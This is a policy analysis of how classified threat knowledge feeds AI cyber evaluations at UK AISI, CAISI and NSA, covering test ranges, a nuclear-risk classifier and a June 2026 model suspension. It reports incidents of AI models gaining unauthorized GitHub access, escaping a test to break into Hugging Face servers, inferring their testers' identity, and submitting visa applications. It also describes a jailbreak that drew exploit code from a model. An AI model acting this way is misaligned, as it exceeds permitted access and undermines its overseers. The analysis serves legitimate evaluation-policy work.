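The British government launched AISI in 2023 inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a civilian ministry. Like CAISI, it has no power to regulate. It has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff of CAISI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The Associated Press puts the funding ratio at eight to one, probably because Transformer adds a loan to CAISI's $10 million a year.

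Transformer also reports that AISI has more influence across government, partly because of who works there. A former chief AI officer of GCHQ became its interim director in September 2025, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Someone who has run AI work at GCHQ knows roughly what the agency holds that would help a tester and whom to ask for it, although having held the job does not give them continuing access.

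The number of AISI employees with clearances does not seem to be public. An employee who regularly worked with SECRET material would normally need the same Security Check clearance as industry secondees at NCSC.

AISI and NCSC also publish together. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* mentions their joint post of 30 March 2026 on how AI can help defenders. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, reports that on the same day NCSC judged attacks by current models to be generally noisy and fairly easy to detect. Outsiders can't tell whether NCSC based that judgement on secret intelligence or on test logs that any specialist could have read.

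UK AISI has kept publishing throughout CAISI's restrictions. In July it released results for two Chinese models that anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. In August it disclosed an accident in which models gained unauthorized access to GitHub, where programmers store code. This happened while AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an old one, using seven models and 122 runs. The security expert Bruce Schneier praised the lessons AISI drew from the accident, according to Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

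### Where the experts came into The Last Ones

Several bodies have described the cyber range The Last Ones, so some of the advice that went into it can be traced. The range simulates a company network of about 20 machines across four subnets. A model starts with access to the network and must steal data from a protected internal database. This requires it to explore the network, exploit flaws, steal passwords, move between machines and reverse-engineer a program.

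AISI groups the 32 steps into nine milestones, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). In AISI's original evaluation, models used a simple program that let them run a command, read the result and choose the next step. They had the standard hacking tools in Kali Linux and could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the range in three of ten attempts in April, and GPT-5.5 later completed it in two of ten, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In May, a later version of Mythos Preview completed it six times, and UK AISI gave GPT-5.5's figure as three. Kimi K3 completed it once and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. With only ten attempts, six successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 31 to 83 percent,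 so the ranking of models with similar scores is uncertain.

Some of the expertise came from SpecterOps, the private firm that later worked on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range. In the firm's sales brochure, *Cyber Ranges for AI* (2026), AISI thanks SpecterOps for helping to design and build the ranges for AISI's research on multi-step attacks. SpecterOps describes its scenarios as attack paths that its staff have followed in clients' real networks. The firm can share this tradecraft without asking an intelligence agency.

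AISI's own specialists contributed too. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), a talk by a member of its staff, explains why AISI began building ranges instead of relying on capture-the-flag puzzles. The puzzles mostly run on Linux, every machine is visible to every other, and nobody is watching for intruders. Real attackers spend much of their effort on exploration that puzzle players would find boring. AISI therefore starts with the risk it wants to study and designs the network as a whole. For example, a document on one machine might reveal how another part of the network is laid out. A program that assembles ranges from standard parts would rarely create that kind of connection.

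Ghanem also describes people solving AISI's tasks as a baseline, and experts grading malicious code by hand. Near the end he says that if there were an easy way to learn where real malicious users get stuck, AISI should be getting that information as well. Without it, he thinks realistic ranges are probably the best approach. This suggests that in early 2025 AISI's test builders could not easily get the knowledge GCHQ is most likely to hold, although cleared colleagues may have known more than he could discuss in public.

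The Last Ones has no active defenders and does not penalise a model for setting off alarms, so NCSC's judgement that AI attacks are noisy would not have affected the score. Zero Energy, for which AISI consulted NCSC, added automated protection. That change may not have come from NCSC's advice, because RAND's published paper *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also recommends tests with active defenders, based on RAND's own experiments.

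### How a secret can change a test

An adviser can influence a test by recommending which tasks to include. Suppose a hypothetical test has ten equally weighted steps, eight for breaking into machines and two for finding valuable files afterwards. A model that completes every break-in step but fails every search step scores 80 percent. An adviser who has read a secret report that foreign teams lose most of their time searching for files recommends four break-in steps and six search steps instead. The same model would now score 40 percent. The tester can take each step from public incident reports and list all ten in the published results, while the reason for the proportions stays secret.

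The proportions of different tasks can still reveal something, since a test that is mostly about searching suggests what the adviser had read. American officials could classify the selection for that reason. Testers can make the proportions less revealing by preparing many more tasks than they need and letting the adviser remove a few. They can also ask for a public justification of each change.

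Adjusting the difficulty is riskier for an agency because it involves numbers. Suppose the testers think a step takes a skilled team 20 hours and ask only whether the real figure is higher. One answer reveals little, but eight yes-or-no answers can identify any whole number from 1 to 200, so an adviser would have to limit the number of questions. Alternatively, the adviser could add decoy servers to the test range until a hired team takes about as long as the foreign team. The testers could then publish a genuine human baseline, but the agency might well object because it would be close to the secret figure.

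Reviewing a network for realism probably reveals the least. The adviser can point out that the passwords are too regular, and a good private hacker might have said the same. A review doesn't catch everything, though, and Zero Energy had a misconfigured router despite NCSC's help.

The tester should also keep the adviser's reasons off the machines that run the test. In an experiment UK AISI published in April 2026, an AI agent in a closed test environment identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research, even though AISI had taken precautions against this. Such an agent could also find an adviser's notes in a configuration file and repeat them in its output.

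Advisers can also remove tasks from a test. An agency that uses a technique itself has a reason to keep it out of a test that AI companies and foreign governments will read about, and it might tell the testers only that the task was unsuitable. There is no public evidence that this has happened at CAISI or AISI, but a published report would not show it if it had.

### What outside readers can check

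Outsiders can check the most when the tasks are public. Any specialist with access to the model can rerun ExploitBench and compare the scores. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, offers whole practice networks on the same terms. In its experiments, current systems left warning signs on defended networks, and their results varied a lot between runs. Readers can therefore check for themselves how noisy the models are, but they can't check NCSC's judgement this way.

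Public tasks lose value over time, though, because developers may train on them, deliberately or not. Ghanem makes this complaint about public puzzles, whose solutions are easy to find online. This is a good reason to keep a range private even if no classified information went into it.

With a private range, readers depend on the description. For The Last Ones, they know the number of machines and steps, the goal, the token limit and several ways the network is unrealistic. They can't inspect the network or learn what an adviser changed. Results for each step would help, because readers could then weight the steps differently. In the invented example, a reader who distrusted the adviser could see that the model had completed every break-in step and failed every search, and draw their own conclusion.

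Testers could also publish who advised them, at what stage, and whether the advice changed the tasks or the scoring. They could do this without revealing the advice. AISI already does part of this by naming NCSC and SpecterOps, but the Kimi K3 assessment does not indicate whether any TRAINS member contributed.

Agreement between CAISI and AISI is weaker evidence than it looks, at least in that assessment, because both relied on the same British range. If an adviser had made the range less realistic, both institutes' results would have had the same flaw. A cleared reviewer from outside the project would be a better check. CAISI could ask NSA to review a British range, and the two governments could publish whether NSA found it realistic. Readers would still have to trust the reviewer, but they would no longer depend on one agency's opinion.

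### Private testing groups

Private groups design some of the most detailed attack scenarios but usually have no agency to sponsor their clearances. The testing firm Irregular, for example, builds the tests in its *CyScenarioBench* around attack trees, which are diagrams of the conditions an attacker has to meet before each step. Its *Introducing SOLVE+* sets out a way to score the difficulty of a whole operation, which the firm notes can take an expert weeks or months. An intelligence agency may know which branches real teams choose and how many weeks they take, and this information could improve both the tests and the scoring.

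TRAINS is a body for government agencies, so a private group cannot simply join. Its most promising route to classified advice is a contract with an agency that needs classified work done and will sponsor its clearance. CAISI or AISI could in principle hire a testing group on these terms. Under American rules, a company that is already cleared can also sponsor a subcontractor, so a developer with Pentagon contracts could bring in its outside testers, though their access would then depend on the company whose model they were judging.

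Individual experts can also try the routes open to company staff, such as a Homeland Security clearance in the United States or a placement at NCSC under Industry 100 in Britain. They would have the same trouble explaining changes to their colleagues, and a firm of 20 people would find it hard to spare one for classified work.

A public institute could instead use the classified advice to make an unclassified product that it can share. AISI already gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and could do the same with a list of features that a realistic network should have. The agency would have to approve that list only once, and private groups in any country could use it. Private groups could also borrow a private range under an agreement not to publish the tasks. This would suit groups that want harder tests, but AISI or CAISI would decide which groups get them.

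## Classified tests that return a score or a tool instead of the secret

An agency can also keep its knowledge secret and give a developer only a product made from it, such as a filter for dangerous questions or a verdict on a model. The developer's staff can then use the product without seeing the intelligence behind it, but this also means they have to take much of the product on trust.

### The nuclear classifier

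In April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet by trying to make it reveal dangerous information. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The secrecy was sensible even though the model was a commercial product, because an expert's question about weapon design can reveal a secret even if the model answers it badly.

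After a year of these tests, NNSA and Anthropic built a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into worrying and harmless ones. According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, NNSA drew up a list of "nuclear risk indicators", signs that distinguish a conversation about developing weapons from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to be shared with Anthropic's staff, who used it to build the classifier.

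During testing of the classifier, NNSA couldn't show Anthropic classified information, and Anthropic couldn't show NNSA its users' private conversations. Anthropic therefore took example prompts from NNSA and generated artificial ones from them, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the process.

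In this preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the weapons questions and raised no false alarms. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were correct. Since all the mistakes were missed weapons questions, the 5.2 percent of weapons questions it missed made up 3.8 percent of all prompts, so about 73 percent of the prompts must have been weapons questions. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 4 percent would label all 80 correctly about one time in 20.

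Even a low false-alarm rate matters when real misuse is rare. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 conversations on nuclear topics are dangerous, and that the classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It would catch about 95 dangerous conversations and flag 999 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in ten would be right. (These figures are invented, apart from the detection rate.)

Anthropic then ran the classifier on a percentage of real conversations. It caught prompts from Anthropic's own red team, whose members did not know it was running. It also wrongly flagged conversations about Middle East news. A second system, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. Anthropic reports that the classifier worked well on real traffic but gives no detection or false-alarm rate for that traffic. It does not seem to have published later test results.

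Another weakness of the test is that NNSA supplied the indicators and example prompts and also checked the labels. If its experts left a topic off the list because even naming it would reveal a secret, the artificial prompts probably left it out too, and the 94.8 percent would not reflect the gap. Only NNSA could know whether this happened. Still, the project put secret expertise into a commercial product in a form uncleared engineers could work with, which few of the other channels have been shown to do. Anthropic also promised to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could copy it.

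### Whether a hacking filter could work the same way

Few people have an honest reason to ask for the details of a nuclear weapon, so the topic of a question is strong evidence of its purpose. Topic is much weaker evidence in hacking, where a mail server's owner, a tester the owner hired, and a thief might all use the same words to ask for a flaw in the server and proof that it works.

Many defenders depend on such requests. When the government's directive led Anthropic to take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline in June 2026, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives asked officials to lift the directive. Many of them regularly used AI models for security audits and training, according to an Associated Press story published by KIRO 7, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. A filter that rejected hacking questions by topic would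 have blocked much of their work.

The owner differs from the thief in having permission, and an agency's files are unlikely to record whether a given user has it. They might describe a foreign group's habits, such as which systems it looks for first and the order of its requests. An agency could turn these habits into indicators that apply across a series of conversations. The nuclear project offers some support for this, since reviewing several conversations together corrected mistakes the classifier made on single ones.

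But unlike the physics of a bomb, a hacking group's habits will change if its accounts keep getting closed, so NSA would have to keep revising its list. With each revision, the group could learn a little more about what NSA had noticed. Questions about software security are also surely far more common than questions about nuclear weapons, so the same false-alarm rate would annoy many more people.

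A filter doesn't measure how well a model can hack, either, so an AI cyber assessment might gain more from NNSA's procedure than from the filter it produced. For example, NSA analysts could read records of a model's practice break-ins and label each one "defenders would notice" or "defenders would miss this", drawing on what they know about real networks. A developer could train an automatic grader on the labels, and its uncleared staff could run it on every new model.

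The grader would be useful because it would contain part of what the analysts know, but that knowledge could leak. Anyone with access to the grader could submit slightly different break-ins until they worked out the rule it uses to score them. NNSA dealt with this problem by deciding at the start which indicators it could release. NSA could do the same, though it might well conclude that no useful indicators were safe to release. There is no public sign that NSA has built such a tool.

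### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 uses a classified test instead. Section 3 gave the Treasury, NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the hacking abilities of AI models and set the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. They had to consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and NIST.

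NSA's director decides whether a model has passed the threshold. The order tells the director to consult the national cyber director, the science adviser, CISA's director and, as appropriate, others in the Defense Department. CAISI, which is part of NIST, can contribute to the design of the test, but the order gives it no role in this decision because NIST is not among those to be consulted.

The order directs officials to share "such assessments" with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". Officials decide how much to share, which could be anything from a single word to a full report. The order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that received nothing would have no claim under it. Because the order mentions researchers, NSA could also inform a civilian evaluator, who would still need a clearance if the result was classified.

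Section 3 also called for a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model still under development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days
- help choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public might wait longer. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump called off its signing in May, hours before it was due. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* quotes David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, calling the change a "game changer" that lets companies comply without delaying their models.

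The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the 30-day review might be too short to identify risks. Thirty days is plenty for running an existing test, since GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed less than a day for AISI's hardest range. But if a new model solved every task in the benchmark, NSA could hardly build harder ones within the month, given that AISI spent five months on that range.

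The order states that nothing in section 3 authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. It therefore does not prevent a company from releasing a covered model without taking part.

### The framework that nobody published

The White House finished the framework by its 1 August deadline. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The benchmark and the threshold are classified, but the order does not classify the framework, and many observers expected to read it. An official said the White House does not "broadcast" everything that is unclassified.

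*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that officials went through the framework on 4 August with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms. People briefed on the meetings then described some of the framework's contents to reporters. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that it defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. During the government's review, officials would store the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and keep detailed logs.

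The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download. The benchmark in section 3(a) covers "AI models" in general, so NSA could in principle measure an open model's hacking ability. But the model's developer would have no agreed way to submit it before release. A warning would be most useful at that stage, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

Only participating companies get the details of the White House's AI framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). It was unclear whether foreign governments could qualify as trusted partners, and the British government did not respond to questions about this. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed as unknown whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a ban could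 matter more to AISI than any briefing, because AISI can't test a model that the developer isn't allowed to share.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework from four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued them on 1 September. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) asks for the text, the terms and the names of the participants, but not the classified benchmark or thresholds. It argues that withholding the framework hinders independent testers. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published detailed analyses within about six weeks. But they and other testers cannot tell whether the government's review looks for this kind of failure, so they may repeat its work or overlook the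 same problems.

### What the companies get back

Outsiders know more about what the companies give than about what they receive. A participating company sees the framework, can ask whether its model is covered, and has some influence over who gets the model early. No company seems to have described a score from NSA or been told publicly which part of an attack its model was best at. NSA's deputy director spoke in August about wanting access to all models, but Defense One notes that his remarks did not establish that the program was fully running.

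The government had reviewed some models before the framework existed. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview on 26 June at the government's request, and Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes this sequence but not what, if anything, officials told OpenAI about the model's hacking ability. People outside the talks expected the framework to resemble the reviews already under way, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

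NSA could return several kinds of result, each of which would help a developer more than the last and reveal more about the test:

| Result | What a developer could do with it | What it might give away |
|---|---|---|
| Covered or not covered | Compare the verdict with its own | Very little from one model |
| An overall score | See how far a model is from the threshold, if it also knows the threshold | Roughly how hard the tasks are |
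| A score for each stage of an attack | Find the stages its own test measures badly | How NSA divides up an attack, and what it considers hard |
| Comments on the model's actions | Correct individual tasks | Some of the tasks, and perhaps the tradecraft behind them |

Even the first row could improve a civilian test over time. Suppose a developer's own test gives one model 55 points and the next 70, and NSA finds that only the second is covered. If the two tests rank models roughly the same way, NSA's threshold lies between 55 and 70 on the developer's scale. If a third model then scores 50 and NSA finds that it is covered, the developer learns that its own test missed something NSA's test detected. But the developer doesn't learn whether the gap is in searching networks, avoiding alarms or something else, so it could spend months improving the wrong tasks.

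A score for each stage would narrow this down without revealing any task. It would probably be the most useful result NSA could return without giving a company its working times or methods. Whether it would be safe to release depends on how closely the test's stages follow what NSA knows about a particular foreign team.

### Senator Warner's account

At a Senate banking committee hearing on 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner, the vice chairman of the intelligence committee, described a test of Mythos. Citing NSA director Joshua Rudd, he said the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours."

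*The Economist* quoted the remark on 14 June, and about a week later social media users turned it into the claim that Mythos had hacked NSA. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached almost all NSA classified systems*, the article's author then explained publicly that this was false and that the breach had happened in an authorized internal test.

On 23 June an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a more modest account of the test. The AP story, carried by KIRO 7, is the best public source on it. The official said Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had run the test together through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for giving selected organizations access to Mythos. The model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but the official cautioned that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. NSA and Anthropic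 declined to comment.

| A tester's question | Warner, citing Rudd | The unnamed official |
|---|---|---|
| What did the model do? | Broke in | Found vulnerabilities |
| In how many systems? | "Almost all" classified systems | No number |
| How fast? | Hours | Hours for certain flaws, with no time given for using them |
| What access did it start with? | Not stated | Not stated |
| How much did people help? | Not stated | Not stated |
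| Did anyone respond to alarms? | Not stated | Not stated |

The first row matters most because most companies' thresholds depend on whether finding a flaw is an early step in a break-in or leads nowhere. News reports don't settle the question. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI* describes an exercise in which NSA used Mythos to probe its own classified networks. The Next Web (2026) stresses that the official's account rests on one person and that nobody claims the model compromised a real system. Warner may have simplified what Rudd said, Rudd may have been talking about a different part of the exercise, or the official may have been downplaying the result.

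Even the meaning of the comparison with weeks is unclear. It may have been a human baseline, the figure that civilian testers most lack, drawn from NSA's records of how long its own people take to break into the same systems. But it may just as well have been a way of saying "very fast".

AISI's report on Zero Energy also had a striking result, but AISI published the test's conditions and flaws with it, so readers can judge how far the result applies to a well-guarded company. Warner's listeners, by contrast, got the remark second-hand and could only decide whether to believe Rudd. A developer that received NSA's verdict in a similar sentence would have reason to worry but wouldn't know which of its own tests to fix.

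### Secret criteria and who judges them

Companies object first to being judged by criteria they can't see. Christopher Koopman, head of the technology policy group Abundance Institute, pointed out that a developer can be given the label even if it declines to join the program, Breaking Defense reports. NSA would find it hard to test an unreleased model without its developer's help, so this applies mainly to models already on the market. The law firm Ropes & Gray adds that developers may not know in advance whether a model will be covered, and that the public never had the chance to comment on the criteria, as it usually does with federal standards. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes the complaint that most employees of AI companies lack the clearances they would need to learn how the system works.

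The usual reply is that the scheme is voluntary and the label has little effect. Under the order, the label mainly makes a model eligible for early government access and for CISA's help in getting the model to defenders. Just Security notes that a mandatory scheme would also have needed a basis in existing law or a new act of Congress.

This reply was stronger on 2 June than ten days later, when the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's two models and gave the company 90 minutes to comply. The Center for American Progress argues that every developer now has to treat a government request as an order, and calls the result a de facto licensing system. OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 two weeks later fits that argument, though OpenAI might have agreed anyway. The critics have a good case that refusing would now be risky, but that doesn't show that NSA's label itself carries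 any penalty. Nobody outside government can tell whether NSA's tests played a part in the action against Anthropic.

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) also argues that NSA has too many roles. NSA helps set the standard, and its director then judges whether a model meets it, so nobody outside the agency is in a position to catch a mistake. NSA also has an interest in the verdict, because it wants access to as many models as possible, and if its director labels a model as covered, the government can ask to use it for a month before anyone else. There is no evidence that this interest has influenced a verdict, but the results are not published, so such evidence could hardly exist.

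Two civilian agencies, CISA and the Treasury, share responsibility for the benchmark, and the director must consult CISA and two White House officials before deciding. This is a real check if CISA has people who understand the tests and are willing to disagree with NSA. But CISA has lost about a third of its staff, and in June officials had CAISI, the civilian body with the most experience of such tests, pause its public reports.

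The Federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centers already have secure buildings and specialist staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The centers would be less independent of NSA than of the developers, since they work under contracts with the Defense Department, which NSA is part of. But a second group of specialists with access to the tasks could at least notice a badly built one, which no outsider can do now.

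The best argument for secrecy is that a published test loses its value once developers train on it. If the threshold were published, a company could also adjust a model until it scored just below it. Attackers would also learn from a published hacking benchmark based on real tradecraft.

These are good reasons to hide the tasks, but civilian bodies hide tasks without classifying everything else about the test. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a new NIST service that grades models on data it keeps exclusive. NSA could publish how many tasks its benchmark has, which stages of an attack they cover, what access a model starts with, and whether anyone defends the network. AISI publishes much of this about its private ranges. These details would not help a developer train on the test, and they would have answered most of the questions Warner's sentence left open.

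## Proposals for a single hub, and the task force formed in October 2026

Several think tanks want a single hub where agencies and AI developers would routinely exchange threat knowledge, including classified knowledge. Their best example of what goes wrong without one is from June 2026, when the Commerce Department cut off two of Anthropic's models and Anthropic disputed that the department had a good reason.

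### The June suspension

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Anyone could use Fable 5, but only a few partners in Project Glasswing got Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards. That Friday at 5:21 p.m., the company received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

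Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the national security concern. Officials had offered only verbal evidence of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They were acting on a report from Amazon researchers, who had prompted the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the administration was also worried about foreign misuse, especially by military and intelligence agencies in China and Russia.

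Anthropic then ran the same test on other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws, and that every model tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit. Anthropic concluded that the technique did not unlock any of the hacking ability that sets Mythos apart. It also said that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. Anthropic had an obvious interest in these conclusions, and the government seems not to have published a technical account to compare them with.

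On 26 June the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day with a new filter. The filter blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Sobhan reports that the department can reimpose the controls if the company breaks these promises or circumstances change. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). Another developer could hardly tell from these terms and Lutnick's statement what requirements its own model would have to meet.

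A classified hub might not have prevented the suspension. Anyone with access to the models could have repeated Amazon's prompts in an evening, without classified information. The two sides lacked someone they both trusted to make the comparison before the letter went out, and CAISI could have done it. A classified channel would have mattered if officials also knew that a foreign group was using the technique, but there is no public sign that they did.

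Anthropic's own remedy is a common scale for jailbreak severity, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale measures how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attack would still need, and how easily other people could discover the technique. Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure but might score high on the last, since Anthropic describes it as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The draft doesn't assign weights to the four measures, so the technique's overall severity is open to argument.

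Classified knowledge could improve the answer to the first question. The "existing tools" available to a novice differ from those of a state team that has built its own, and NSA may know what that team's tools can do.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its models, staff to help with testing, a share of its computing power and quick notice of serious jailbreaks. The published terms do not commit the government to tell Anthropic anything in return.

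### Where to put a hub

Hersman proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center, whose staff would handle classified threat data and companies' sensitive data together every day. The staff would write risk assessments, run classified evaluations of frontier models, and pass companies' reports of suspicious users to the security agencies. She doesn't choose a host for the center. She models it on the National Counterterrorism Center, a part of ODNI that brings NSA's technical staff together with the CIA's analysts and has legal rules for protecting information about Americans.

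Rosen and Covino, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, propose dividing the work between two existing bodies. ODNI would collect the classified intelligence, and CAISI would handle companies' risk reports and outside groups' evaluations. ODNI could then combine the two and send better warnings to CISA and other agencies that defend networks. Testers are not among the named recipients, though CAISI would be working with ODNI and could ask for the warnings.

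According to Hersman, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, also argues for sharing intelligence with frontier developers, and CNAS's report *Prepared not Paralyzed* recommends more information sharing with the AI industry. There is therefore fairly broad agreement that developers should be told more. Finding a host for the hub is harder because each candidate has a serious weakness.

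ODNI has the best access to secrets, and its director can settle disputes between agencies over a tear line, which no civilian body can do. But its future is uncertain. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Senator Tom Cotton, chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote in June that he had long favored shrinking or even abolishing ODNI and wanted its officers back at their home agencies. If a hub there took two years to build, ODNI might no longer be able to run it soon after it opened.

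The national cyber director's office is closer to the president. Congress created it in 2021 to oversee the government's response to new cyber problems. But Lawfare doubts that the office was driving the response to Mythos, and asks whether it is set up to handle risks beyond cybersecurity.

CAISI understands the models best but has little money. Rosen and Covino want Congress to establish CAISI in law and give it at least $84 million a year, more than eight times its present $10 million. IFP, a think tank, asks for the same sum in its plan for handling AI that automates AI research, and would let CAISI advise senior officials and frontier companies directly. More money would not solve the problem that a developer reporting a worrying result to CAISI is reporting it to part of the Commerce Department, which suspended Fable 5.

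The fusion center is, on paper, the most promising design for AI cyber tests, because the same cleared people would read the intelligence and evaluate the models. If a test gave too little weight to finding valuable files, they could notice and correct it without writing to another agency. However, Hersman would start with biological risks, where she thinks existing channels are weakest, so cyber evaluators would have to wait until the center took on more subjects.

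### Who would get in, and the idea of a reserve

Hersman expects clearances for company staff to remain slow and limited to US citizens, so she would rely on a small cleared core, with one-time read-ins for some others and tear lines for everyone else. Companies and agencies would share the costs, partly because government salaries can't match those at AI labs. The companies would also lend some staff.

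Companies may also need legal protection before they take part. Under export control law, a developer that passes on a finding with a weapons use can face civil penalties or criminal charges. Hersman argues that this makes silence the safer choice, and she suggests relief from liability and export controls for companies that share in good faith. To reduce antitrust problems, the center would collect and combine anonymized data from companies so that they would not have to exchange it with each other.

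Rosen and Covino propose a different answer to the shortage of cleared people, a National AI Reserve Corps of experts whom the government would vet and clear in advance. The government could then call them up as special government employees, a legal status for people who serve at most 130 days a year. A reservist could start within days instead of waiting months for a clearance, though an agency would still have to approve access to any compartment.

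The same plan includes an emergency council called REACT, which would bring in reservists once an AI incident passed a defined level of severity. The June case probably would not have qualified, because nobody had told Anthropic of any harm from the bypass. Yet the government badly needed a quick second opinion that weekend from people who understood both the model and the threat.

An adviser who knows how foreign teams spend their time is also most useful when testers start building a test, rather than during an emergency. A reserve would do more for AI cyber assessments if CAISI could call up two or three members whenever it starts building a new range. The proposal does not rule this out, but it describes the corps mainly as a response to crises.

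Conflicts of interest are the other difficulty. Many of the best candidates work for AI developers or own shares in them, and a reservist from one company might have to judge a rival's model. The reservist might also return to work with a good idea of how a model can score well on NSA's tests. The government could exclude current employees, but the remaining academics, private testers and former officials would know less about unreleased models. Staff on loan to a fusion center would have the same conflicts. Barring reservists from working on a competitor's model would prevent the most serious conflicts, but would leave fewer reservists available for each case.

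### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, shortly after AI executives signed a voluntary accord at the White House, President Trump announced an AI task force that he calls the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

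Trump told the task force to coordinate the federal effort and to consult AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers and religious organizations, among others. It must also report on AI's risks and opportunities and determine the federal government's responsibilities, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story quoted in Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026). These publicly announced tasks do not include giving developers or testers classified threat knowledge.

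The task force's leaders adopted a charter at their first official meeting on 15 October. This started a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that they asked the president's science advisers to evaluate risk in cybersecurity and infrastructure, in biosecurity, and in "model control and accountability". Bloomberg, citing the White House, reported that the meeting did not cover new laws or rules.

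*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the accord. Michael is to build a system for AI labs to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The leaders have told companies that they will not tolerate late notice. Their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

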